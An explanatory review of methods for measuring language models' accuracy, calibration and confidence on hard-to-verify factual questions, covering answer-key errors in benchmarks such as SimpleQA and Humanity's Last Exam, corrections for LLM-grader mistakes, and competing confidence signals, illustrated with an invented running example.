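# Reporting accuracy, structural correctness and confidence for language models on hard-to-verify factual questions

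## Checking a model's answers to factual questions

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. When given a question, it continues with an answer. People now use these answers in medicine, law and scientific work. Researchers test the models by asking them many questions and marking the answers.

A model's answers can be assessed for outcome accuracy, structural correctness and confidence. Outcome accuracy is the share of answers whose final content is right. Structural correctness is whether the steps, facts and sources behind an answer are sound, and whether the model's answers to related questions can all be true together. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being right. The simplest measure of it is stated confidence, a percentage the model writes out when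 asked. All three are easy to measure for a question like "What is the capital of France?", but much harder when the right answer is difficult to find or not yet known.

### From question to score

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 subject experts. Hummingbirds, for example, have a pair of small oval bones near the tail, inside the sheet of tendon that anchors a tail muscle, and one question is how many paired tendons such a bone supports.

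The model receives a question and an instruction to reply with an explanation, an answer, and a confidence between 0% and 100%. For example, it might write a paragraph of bird anatomy, then a number, then "80%". A second language model acts as the grader, the person or program that decides whether an answer is right. It receives the question, the reply and the answer key, which is the reference answer supplied by the question's author. It picks out the final answer, compares it with the key, and records yes or no along with the 80%. The grader is told not to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer. After 2,500 questions, the share of yeses is the model's accuracy, and comparing the confidences with the yeses and noes shows whether the model's confidence was justified.

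The rules for grading replies that lack a usable answer or confidence matter. The grader in *Humanity's Last Exam* enters 100% when a reply contains no confidence. For refusals and unreadable replies, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, picks an answer at random and enters 25%, the confidence of a blind guess among four options.

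The model's explanation does not affect the mark, so an answer can be marked correct even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. In an invented example that is easy to check, a model is asked for the year of the Treaty of Tordesillas. It answers 1494 with 95% confidence, reasoning that the treaty settled the quarrel over Naples that led Charles VIII of France to invade Italy that year. The year is correct, but Spain and Portugal signed the treaty to divide newly reached lands overseas, and the French invasion only happened to fall in the same year.

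This reply earns full marks for outcome accuracy but fails on structure, because the step that leads to the date is false. The 95% confidence is unjustified even though the date is right, since the same reasoning about a treaty signed a year earlier would have produced a wrong date with the same confidence. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, call this "spurious correctness" and report that tests whose questions require several linked facts often reward it. When a model reached a right answer through faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged the question's author to alter the question, for instance by adding answer choices. This makes lucky correct answers rarer but leaves the explanations ungraded.

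### Four ways a question can be hard to verify

A question can be hard to answer but easy to verify. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked models for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, and for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A model may have no way of knowing either answer, but anyone with the book or a dated photograph of the street can check it in seconds. A question is hard to verify when it is difficult to mark an answer right or wrong, and this happens in four ways.

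Sometimes the answer exists but is hard to check. Confirming the answer to the hummingbird question, for example, takes an anatomist or a dissection. Phan and colleagues did not expect their reviewers, who all held graduate degrees, to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. They later had experts audit samples of 200 questions, and their final estimate was that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. On a subset in biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

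A faulty answer key marks some correct answers wrong, and better models lose more points as a result. If the key were wrong on every question where experts disagreed with it, a flawless model would score about 85%, while a model with a true accuracy of 5% would lose less than one point. Experts can also disagree with a correct key, so the real ceiling is probably higher. Long replies add to the work of checking. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected replies to graduate-level science questions, with an average length of roughly 2,400 tokens, or word fragments. They chose questions with multiple-choice or numerical answers so that a program could mark the replies. This is a sensible way to save work, but it shifts evaluation towards the last line of a reply and away from the reasoning above it.

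Other questions are disputed. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" The collapse of Roman institutions supports answering yes, but the intellectual high points of the Islamic and Carolingian worlds support answering no. If the answer key contains only one answer, the score measures agreement with whoever wrote the key. If it contains both, no model can get the question wrong, so such questions raise accuracy without testing anything.

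A question can also have several valid answers when nobody disputes the facts, because its wording allows more than one reading. The answer to "What is the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust?" is granite for the continents and mafic rock, the dark kind that includes basalt, for the ocean floor. If the answer key lists only granite, a grader will mark "mafic rock" wrong and the measured accuracy will be too low. Adding the other valid answers to the key corrects this.

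The effect of ambiguity on confidence is harder to repair. A model that divides its probability between two right answers looks just as uncertain as one that lacks the answer. Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared six measures of model uncertainty and found that they predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. On highly ambiguous questions, the error rate was similar whether the model's uncertainty was low or high. According to figures the researchers cite, ambiguous questions make up more than half of the natural queries in one widely used collection and about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a quiz collection that was not designed to be ambiguous.

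Finally, the answer may not be settled yet. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gathered 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Because there is no answer key, language models screen each candidate answer to rule out false ones, and people examine the rest. The best model at the time passed the screening on 15% of the questions. This figure is the share of questions with an answer worth examining, not the model's accuracy, which can't be known until people have examined those answers.

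Such a score also needs a date. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was an open question until last month. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He had written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and a day later independent mathematicians announced that several checkers had confirmed it. A model that answered "true, 90% confident" on 19 November could earn no mark that day and a full mark by the 21st, although the model had not changed.

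Test designers often avoid these problems by leaving out the questions that cause them. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a test that admits only questions with one indisputable, unchanging answer, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) likewise sets aside ambiguity and contested claims. This makes the answer key cleaner, but it also means that much of the evidence about model confidence comes from questions with settled answers and may not apply to questions whose answers are in doubt.

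### Calibration and a running example

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model's answers are right. If 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, the model is calibrated at that level. If fewer are right, it is overconfident at that level, and if more are right, it is underconfident. Calibration is a property of groups of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so the Tordesillas reply alone can't show whether 95% was too high.

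An invented set of 100 questions, which will serve from here on, makes this concrete. No real model produced these numbers.

| What the model does | Questions | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with 90% confidence | 50 | 38 | 76% |
| Answers with 60% confidence | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Declines to answer | 20 | none | not applicable |

The model attempts 80 of the 100 questions and gets 50 right, so its accuracy is 50% on all questions and 62.5% on those it attempted. Either figure is correct if it is labeled. The model is overconfident at both confidence levels, since its answers at 90% are right 76% of the time and its answers at 60% are right 40% of the time. With 50 answers at 90% and 30 at 60%, its mean confidence is 78.75%. The confidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy on the same answers, here 78.75 minus 62.5, or 16.25 points. This is the quantity that ffrench-Constant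 and colleagues call the "calibration gap". Subtracting the 50% accuracy instead would give 28.75 points, but it would compare confidence on 80 questions with accuracy on 100.

A model can be well calibrated and still give very bad answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence. It has no calibration error, while a model that is always right and states 0% has the largest possible error. Yona and colleagues describe a model that gives 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help pick out the wrong answers. It lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The model in the table has some discrimination, since its 90% answers are right more often than its 60% answers, even though both confidence levels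 are too high.

Models can be overconfident or underconfident, and the gap between confidence and accuracy depends on both the model and the questions. Phan and colleagues found severe overconfidence in every model they tested in early 2025. GPT-4o, for example, answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89%. The choice of questions partly explains these figures, because the organisers admitted a question only if leading models had failed on it. Almost any confidence will look excessive on a test built from a model's failures. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did not filter their questions this way. On their questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident in two of them.

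### Two gaps between knowing and saying

It is common to hear that a model knows something other than what it says. The phrase covers two different claims.

A model has unexpressed knowledge when some other test can draw out right answers that its ordinary answers do not contain. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge in three fairly small models, using about 1,700 questions. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. For 9% of the questions, none of the sampled answers was right, but when the researchers added the right answer by hand, the classifier scored it above every wrong candidate. Whether this counts as knowledge is debatable, because recognising an answer that someone else supplies is easier than producing it, for people as well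 as for models.

The other claim is about unexpressed doubt, which is uncertainty that can be detected in a model's repeated answers or internal activity but is missing from what it states. A useful test from Yona and colleagues is whether a model that says "I am confident" would probably give the same answer if asked again. Often it would not. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that small models answered between 16% and 29% of ten-option questions correctly, while their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Their stated confidence was also 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the probabilities they assigned to the tokens in their answers. A good part of the excess confidence was therefore doubt that the models did not express. These gaps may not be the same size in larger models.

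The rest of the excess arises when a model is wrong with no sign of doubt anywhere. Its stated confidence then matches its internal state, but the internal state is mistaken. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes".

A model may have both unexpressed knowledge, which makes it look worse than it is, and unexpressed doubt, which makes it look more confident than it is. In the running example, the model gave 12 wrong answers at 90% confidence. For any one of these, another method might have recovered the right answer, or the model might have given several different answers when asked repeatedly, or both, or neither. The table doesn't show which, and the remedies differ. Drawing out unexpressed knowledge would raise the number of right answers above 50, while drawing out unexpressed doubt would leave that number at 50 and lower the mean confidence from 78.75%.

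## Deciding which answers count as right

The accuracy of 62.5% in the running example means that a grader compared 80 answers with a key and passed 50. This is an estimate of how often the model was right. It can be wrong if the key contains a wrong answer or the grader misjudges whether a reply matches the key. More research can correct errors in the key. Experts can mark a sample of the same answers to show how often the grader errs and in which direction.

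### How SimpleQA built its answer key

SimpleQA's method still matters because later tests reuse its questions and grades. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was made. One annotator wrote a question and an answer, and linked a web page that supported the answer. Each question had to have a single answer. Annotators could ask in which city Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not simply where they met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. At least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models also had to be wrong. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept a question only if the two answers matched and the supporting pages came from at least two websites. This left 4,326 questions.

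The grader, a version of ChatGPT, compares each reply with the key and assigns one of three grades. A reply is correct if it contains the key's full answer and contradicts none of it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the key in any way, and "not attempted" if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it.

To find out how many faults remained, the researchers had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader rejected 56 answers, and the researchers read them all. The grader had wrongly rejected 15. In 13 cases, the annotator had given an incomplete answer or misread a source. The other 28 were due to faults in the test, so the researchers estimated the test's error rate at about 3%. Some questions asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another had two right answers because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same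 exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

The true share of wrong reference answers is probably higher than 3%. This check catches a wrong answer only when the third annotator disagrees with it, so it misses errors that all three annotators took from the same web page. Wikipedia was among the sources for roughly 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

An error in the answer key usually makes a model lose credit for a correct answer. Suppose the key in the running example were wrong on 3% of questions, whether or not the model knew the answer. The measured accuracy of 62.5% would then be 97% of the true accuracy, which would be 64.4%, and the confidence gap would shrink from 16.25 points to 14.3. If the key were wrong on 15.4% of questions, the share on which experts disagreed with *Humanity's Last Exam*, the true accuracy would be 73.9% and the gap would be 4.9 points, so most of the apparent overconfidence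 would come from errors in the key.

### What later repairs changed

A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) reviewed the same questions for *SimpleQA Verified*. They found wrong answers in the key, dead or irrelevant links, and a lot of repetition, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. As they cut the set to 1,000 questions, they tracked Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones.

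| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose publishers restrict AI companies' use of their sites | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
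| Accept a range of values for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most of the cuts were for reasons other than wrong answers. Ambiguity and conflicting sources account for 145 of them, or 12% of the 1,218 questions that remained at that stage. This figure is not comparable with the original estimate of 3%. When Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Good models appear to get a question wrong when its answer key is faulty, so preferring hard questions also selects for faulty keys. *Humanity's Last Exam* carries the same risk because it admitted only questions that leading models had failed.

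The final score is almost the same as the first because two changes largely offset each other. Cleaning the key and loosening the rule for numbers raised the score by 4.4 points, and removing the easiest questions lowered it by 2.8. On an unchanged set of questions, loosening the rule for numbers alone raised the score by 1.9 points. SimpleQA's grader had required numbers to match to the last significant figure, so it marked wrong a reply that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019, because the key gave 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts must still match exactly, mid-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%.

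The average score across all 13 models barely changed, but some models' scores changed more. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. GPT-4o's errors partly determined which questions stayed, and the two Claude models are close relatives of another model used in the selection, so these three losses don't show that the old answer key had inflated the models' scores.

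Two tests in current use were revised in similar ways in 2026. One of them, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its maker, the testing company Artificial Analysis, cut it from 6,000 questions to 3,000 for version 1.1. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and 600 that were already public, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that models score 2 points lower on average, on a scale from −100 to 100, with a median drop of 0.6. On its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company attributes the lower scores to the removal of easy questions. That is plausible, but because the company corrected the key at the same time, nobody can tell from the totals how much the corrections raised scores. Even a few remaining errors would matter, because the leading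 model, Claude Fable 5.2, now answers 79% of the questions correctly. If 3% of the key were still wrong, those questions could make up a seventh of the model's failures.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created *Humanity's Last Exam*, cleaned and refined its questions with input from researchers and released 1,000 of them as HLE-Diamond. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra scored 64%. Both answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but on the knowledge questions Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. These scores are not directly comparable with those on the original test, partly because Artificial Analysis ran only the text questions from the original, while 272 of the HLE-Diamond questions include an image. Artificial Analysis gives models that cannot read images only the text, but still grades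 them on all 1,000 questions.

### Partial, hedged and disputed answers

Some replies are hard to grade even with a perfect key. One SimpleQA question asks for the day, month and year on which Carrie Underwood's album "Cry Pretty" was certified Gold. The key is October 23, 2018. By the written definition, the reply "2018" is "not attempted", since it leaves out part of the answer and contradicts none of it. But the worked examples in the grader's instructions suggest that it is incorrect. In those examples, "Malia" is an incorrect answer to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, while a reply that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other name is "not attempted". In the check with the third annotator, the grader rejected answers that gave only a year when the question asked for a month and year.

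AA-Omniscience avoids the problem by adding a fourth grade for partial answers. This works better when the test also measures confidence, because if a model answers "2018" with 90% confidence, the 90% may well apply only to the year. Haas and colleagues also found problems with precision in the SimpleQA answer key, where some dates were more exact than the question required and others were not exact enough.

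Answers that hedge between several names are also hard to grade. Under SimpleQA's original instructions, a reply that offers several pairs of names for the Obama children and settles on none is incorrect, even if one pair is right. Haas and colleagues found such cases by having the grader mark each reply ten times, with its output set to be more random, and reading the replies whose grades varied most. Under their new instructions, a reply that mentions several candidates is graded on the one it finally chooses. If it chooses none, it counts as "not attempted".

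Both rules are defensible, but they produce different results. Suppose 5 of the 18 wrong answers at 60% confidence in the running example were hedges of this kind. If they count as not attempted, the model has attempted 75 questions instead of 80, still with 50 right. Its accuracy on attempted questions rises from 62.5% to 66.7%, its mean confidence from 78.75% to 80%, and its confidence gap falls from 16.25 points to 13.3. Accuracy on all 100 questions stays at 50%, which is a good reason to report both accuracy figures.

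Reputable sources sometimes contradict each other. Wei and colleagues found that the History Channel's website and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. A test designer can drop the question, accept both dates, or treat one source as authoritative. Haas and colleagues generally dropped such questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test in which Wikipedia must explicitly support every answer, because the test covers facts that were probably in a model's training data. Relying on one source keeps the answer key consistent, but a model that gives a more accurate date learned from an archive will be marked wrong.

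### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader can fail a right answer or pass a wrong one. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers it fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses these two numbers to correct a measured accuracy, with a formula that epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

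Let θ be the model's true accuracy. Right answers make up a share θ of the total, and the grader passes q₁ of them. Wrong answers make up 1 − θ, and the grader passes 1 − q₀ of those by mistake. The share that it passes altogether is therefore

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ(q₁ + q₀ − 1) + (1 − q₀), which rearranges to

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

Suppose the grader in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85. With p = 0.625, the formula gives 0.475 / 0.80, or 59.4%. As a check, 47.5 of the 80 attempts are right on average, and the grader passes about 45.1 of these and about 4.9 of the 32.5 wrong ones, for a total of 50. Mean confidence is still 78.75%, so the confidence gap widens from 16.25 points to 19.4.

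The correction changes measured accuracy much more at 60% confidence than at 90%. If the grader's error rates are the same at both levels, accuracy falls from 40% to 31.25% for the 60% answers and rises from 76% to 76.25% for the 90% answers. A lenient grader accepts more wrong answers where the model makes more mistakes, so it hides overconfidence mostly in the low-confidence answers.

For the same reason, a grader's errors raise the scores of weak models and lower those of strong ones. The errors cancel out when a model's true accuracy is (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁), which is 75% for this grader. Above that, the grader wrongly rejects more answers than it wrongly accepts, so a model that is right 90% of the time would score 87%. The grader also shrinks the difference between any two models by a fifth, because a change in θ changes p by only q₁ + q₀ − 1, or 0.80, times as much.

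Correcting the bias makes the estimate less precise. If experts measured q₁ and q₀ on 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the variance formula of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% margin of about 14 points either side of 59.4%, compared with about 11 points for the uncorrected figure. With only 80 attempts, the 3-point correction is much smaller than the sampling error. Using thousands of questions would make the sampling error small but would not remove the bias.

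The formula assumes that the experts' marks are correct. If the experts check each answer against the key, the formula corrects for the grader's mistakes but not for errors in the key. If they look up the facts themselves, a right answer marked wrong because of an error in the key lowers the measured sensitivity, so the formula corrects for both kinds of error. For a hard-to-verify question, looking up the facts takes the most work, and the experts may not agree on what they find.

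### One correction for two models

If a grader's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right, experts need to measure them only once, and the same correction will work for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, whose known answers let him compare each estimate with the true accuracy. He used two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and two larger ones as graders. The graders' task was harder than usual because they had no answer key and saw only a model's reasoning, with the final answer removed. They had to judge whether that reasoning led to the correct option.

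On the biology questions, the grader Mistral Large marked 98.8% of Qwen's right answers as correct but only 74.6% of Gemma's, although Gemma was the more accurate model. The estimates of Gemma's lead in accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Qwen's error rates applied to both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
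| Each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected grades already put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much larger. When both models share q₁ and q₀, the estimated lead is the difference in pass rates divided by q₁ + q₀ − 1. For Qwen's answers that divisor was about 0.38, so a false deficit of 12.7 points became one of 33. Using separate error rates for each model removed the bias towards Qwen but left an interval too wide to be useful.

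In mathematics the graders were better, and the difference between the two models' divisors, q₁ + q₀ − 1, could have been chance. With Mistral Large as the grader, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, although the models were actually within 0.3 points of each other. One reason is that models with similar divisors can have different error rates. Mistral Large passed 94.7% of Qwen's right answers and 88.7% of Gemma's, a gap too large to be chance. A shared correction can therefore mislead even when the divisors are similar, particularly when the models are close in accuracy.

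The method that did best, prediction-powered inference, starts from the experts' marks and uses the grader only to adjust them. Experts mark a sample of the model's answers, and the grader marks both that sample and the full test. The estimate is

expert accuracy on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on the test − grader's pass rate on the sample).

The weight λ depends on how informative the grader is. In the running example, suppose experts mark 40 more answers from the same model and find 24 right (60%), while the grader passes 26 (65%). The grader passed 62.5% of the main set, which suggests the sample was slightly easier. With the sensitivity and specificity assumed earlier, the best weight is about 0.8, and the estimate is 60 − 0.8 × 2.5, or 58%. With a useless grader, λ falls to zero and the estimate is the experts' 60%. The error-rate formula has no such safeguard, because its divisor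 shrinks towards zero as the grader gets worse.

Prediction-powered inference requires experts to mark answers from every new model. Lee and colleagues also object that it becomes biased if the marked sample contains a different mix of answers from the test. The error-rate formula can still work in that case, provided the grader's error rates hold steady. The choice depends on which assumption is safer. A researcher who can draw a random sample of each model's answers has little reason to worry about the mix, and Fiedler's results show that the assumption of steady error rates can fail badly. Even so, prediction-powered inference overstated Gemma's lead in biology by about 10 points.

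These results come from unusually weak graders. Wei and colleagues, whose grader had an answer key, disagreed with the grader on only 2 of 300 replies. But hard-to-verify questions usually lack a trustworthy key, so Fiedler's biology case represents them better than SimpleQA does.

### Graders that favour short answers

A grader's mistakes can also make one way of measuring confidence look better than another. Researchers compare these methods by discrimination, which is how often a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one. Random grading errors make every method look worse, but errors related to something that also affects confidence give some methods an unfair advantage.

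Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that answer length has this effect. Many studies have graded replies with a formula instead of a model. A common one measures word overlap between the reply and the key, and passes replies that score above 0.5. A correct ten-word sentence containing "Wout Weghorst" scores 0.33 when the key is just his name, so it fails. The wrong date "October 24, 2018" scores 0.67 against the key "October 23, 2018", so it passes.

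One simple measure of confidence multiplies the probabilities the model gave each word of its answer. Like the overlap test, it favours short answers. With a probability of 0.9 per word, a two-word answer gets 0.81 and a ten-word answer gets 0.35. Long answers therefore tend both to receive low confidence and to fail the overlap test, so part of the measure's apparent ability to detect errors comes from answer length.

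Santilli and colleagues tested how much the grading method matters by running eight confidence methods on four models and four sets of questions, changing only how the answers were graded. The ranking of the confidence methods changed across the seven grading methods they tried. Answer length alone was a competitive confidence measure when answers were graded by word overlap or by a numerical comparison of meaning, but it came last when language models did the grading. Human annotators marked 450 of the answers, and the language models' grades matched theirs most closely.

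This favours language models as graders, with some reservations. A model that both supplies the confidence and grades the answers may repeat its mistakes. Santilli and colleagues also suggest that a grader might respond to vocabulary or style when a model puts its confidence into words. The grader in *Humanity's Last Exam* sees the stated confidence in the reply it marks. Removing the percentage before grading would be an easy precaution.

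### Scoring against a split of opinion

So far every answer has been marked right or wrong, but for a disputed fact the key could instead record how opinion divides. If 7 of 10 experts answer yes, the key holds 0.7, a probabilistic label. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, proposes a way to score confidence against such labels. The method sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and mean label in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. When every label is 0 or 1, this is the same as the usual measure of calibration error.

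Answer keys based on the majority expert view reward models for being certain when experts disagree. Suppose experts split 7 to 3 in favour of yes on each of ten yes-or-no questions. One model answers yes to all ten with 70% confidence, and another does so with 100% confidence. The majority key marks every answer right, so the first model looks 30 points underconfident and the second looks perfectly calibrated. Against probabilistic labels, which give yes a 70% probability, the first model has no calibration error and the second is 30 points overconfident.

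The effect can be large enough to matter in the running example. If 10 of the 38 right answers at 90% confidence were on questions with this 7-to-3 split, they would count as 7 right answers instead of 10. Before any correction for the grader, accuracy on attempted questions would fall from 62.5% to 58.75%, and the confidence gap would grow from 16.25 points to 20.

Leznik's evidence comes from simulations in which the correct probability was known exactly. A model that always gave this probability had no error under the new measure. Under the usual one, its error stayed at about 0.115 with either 500 or 10,000 cases, because Leznik had used a cut-off to turn each probability into a yes or no. If the outcomes instead occur at random with the stated probabilities, 70% of the cases labelled 0.7 come out as yes, and the usual error shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. Leznik acknowledges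 this at one point but wrongly argues at another that the error persists. Probabilistic labels are therefore most useful when the outcomes will never be known, or when there are too few to average.

Real labels are also much less certain than simulated ones. With ten experts, a 7 to 3 split has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so a different panel could easily have split 5 to 5 or 9 to 1. The label is 0.7 whether the experts disagree because the evidence is weak or because they read the question in two ways. Where a fact does exist, the majority can be wrong about it, so a model can predict expert opinion well and still give the wrong answer.

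## Choosing what to count as the model's confidence

The mean confidence of 78.75% in the running example comes from percentages the model wrote next to its answers. A researcher who measured confidence another way could have found a different confidence gap for the same 80 answers. A confidence signal is any number between 0 and 1 that someone treats as the model's probability of being right. Most research uses stated confidence, token probability, P(True) or agreement among repeated samples.

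### Four numbers for one answer

Suppose a model answers "1494" when asked for the year of the Treaty of Tordesillas. The figures that follow are invented.

To get stated confidence, the researcher prompts the model for a percentage, or for a phrase such as "very likely", which the researcher then converts to a percentage. This works with any model that returns text, but it assumes that the model can judge its chance of being right and report it. The model generates "95%" the same way it generates any other text, so the number may only imitate how people talk about certainty.

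At each step of writing an answer, a model computes a probability for every possible next token. Token probability measures confidence by combining the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If the model gave 0.9 to "149" and then 0.8 to "4", the whole answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Products shrink as answers get longer, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which here is √0.72 ≈ 0.85. Both versions assume that text to which the model gives a high probability is also likely to be true. They also require token probabilities, which companies often withhold for closed models.

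*P(True)* comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from Anthropic. A second prompt shows the model the question and its own answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The signal is the probability that the next token is "True". Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, compute it from the raw scores ℓ that the model gives to the two words:

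P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ_True − ℓ_False)).

If the logit for "True" is 2 higher than the logit for "False", P(True) is 0.88. This method also requires access to the model's logits, and it assumes that the model can recognise a wrong answer it has just produced.

To measure agreement, the researcher asks the same question several times, say ten, with random sampling turned on. If eight replies say 1494, the agreement is 80%. Using agreement as confidence assumes that a model's answers vary less when it has learned the fact than when it hasn't. The method needs only the model's text output, but every extra sample takes more compute, and someone has to decide which replies mean the same thing. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, drew 20 samples per question and used GPT-4o to make that decision, so a grader's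 mistakes can affect the measured confidence as well as the measured accuracy.

The same answer has now received confidence scores of 95%, 72%, 85%, 88% and 80%. Even a single signal can be computed in more than one way. In multiple-choice tests, token probability usually means the probability of the option's letter. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to "B", 0.20 to the other letters combined and 0.50 to words that could open a sentence, such as "The". Its confidence in B is 30%, or 60% if the researcher normalises over the letters alone (0.30/0.50). *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports that its choice of normalisation changed calibration error by 0.149 on average.

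P(True) has the same problem. When token probabilities are unavailable, some researchers ask the true-or-false question repeatedly and use the share of "true" replies. Others ask the model to write down the probability that its answer is true, which is a second stated confidence.

### Stated confidence against the other signals

The best-known comparison is *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B on trivia, school science and questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4's stated percentages had a calibration error of 0.024 on trivia, against 0.078 for what the researchers called its conditional probabilities. The figures were 0.201 and 0.219 on science, and 0.350 and 0.445 on misconceptions. For Claude 1, however, stated percentages were the worse of the two measures on science and misconceptions.

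For most of the models, Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers. These models did not offer token probabilities, so they estimated them by drawing ten answers and taking the share of the most common one. Later papers nonetheless cite the result as evidence that stated confidence is better calibrated than a model's own probabilities. Tian and colleagues also found that asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, often helped. With four guesses, GPT-4's error on science questions fell from 0.201 to 0.056.

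Separate evidence indicates that training a model to hold conversations makes its token probabilities less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare six open models before and after this training. The training raised the calibration error of the answer-letter probabilities by 13.1 points on average, and presenting the questions as a chat added another 2.7.

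Two studies from 2026 rank stated confidence and agreement in opposite orders. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They measured discrimination by AUROC, which is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. Stated confidence scored 0.956 and agreement 0.765 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.937 and 0.790 for Claude. Wang, Ni and colleagues tested the older Llama 3.1 70B on questions with a single right answer, and agreement scored 0.802 and stated confidence 0.584.

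Both the models and the way of measuring agreement differ. Meyer and colleagues drew only three extra samples, so their agreement could take just four values, and many right and wrong answers tied. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight, which is very few for comparing signals. Agreement can fail because a model that has learned a misconception will repeat it as consistently as a fact. In four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Claude's, all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer.

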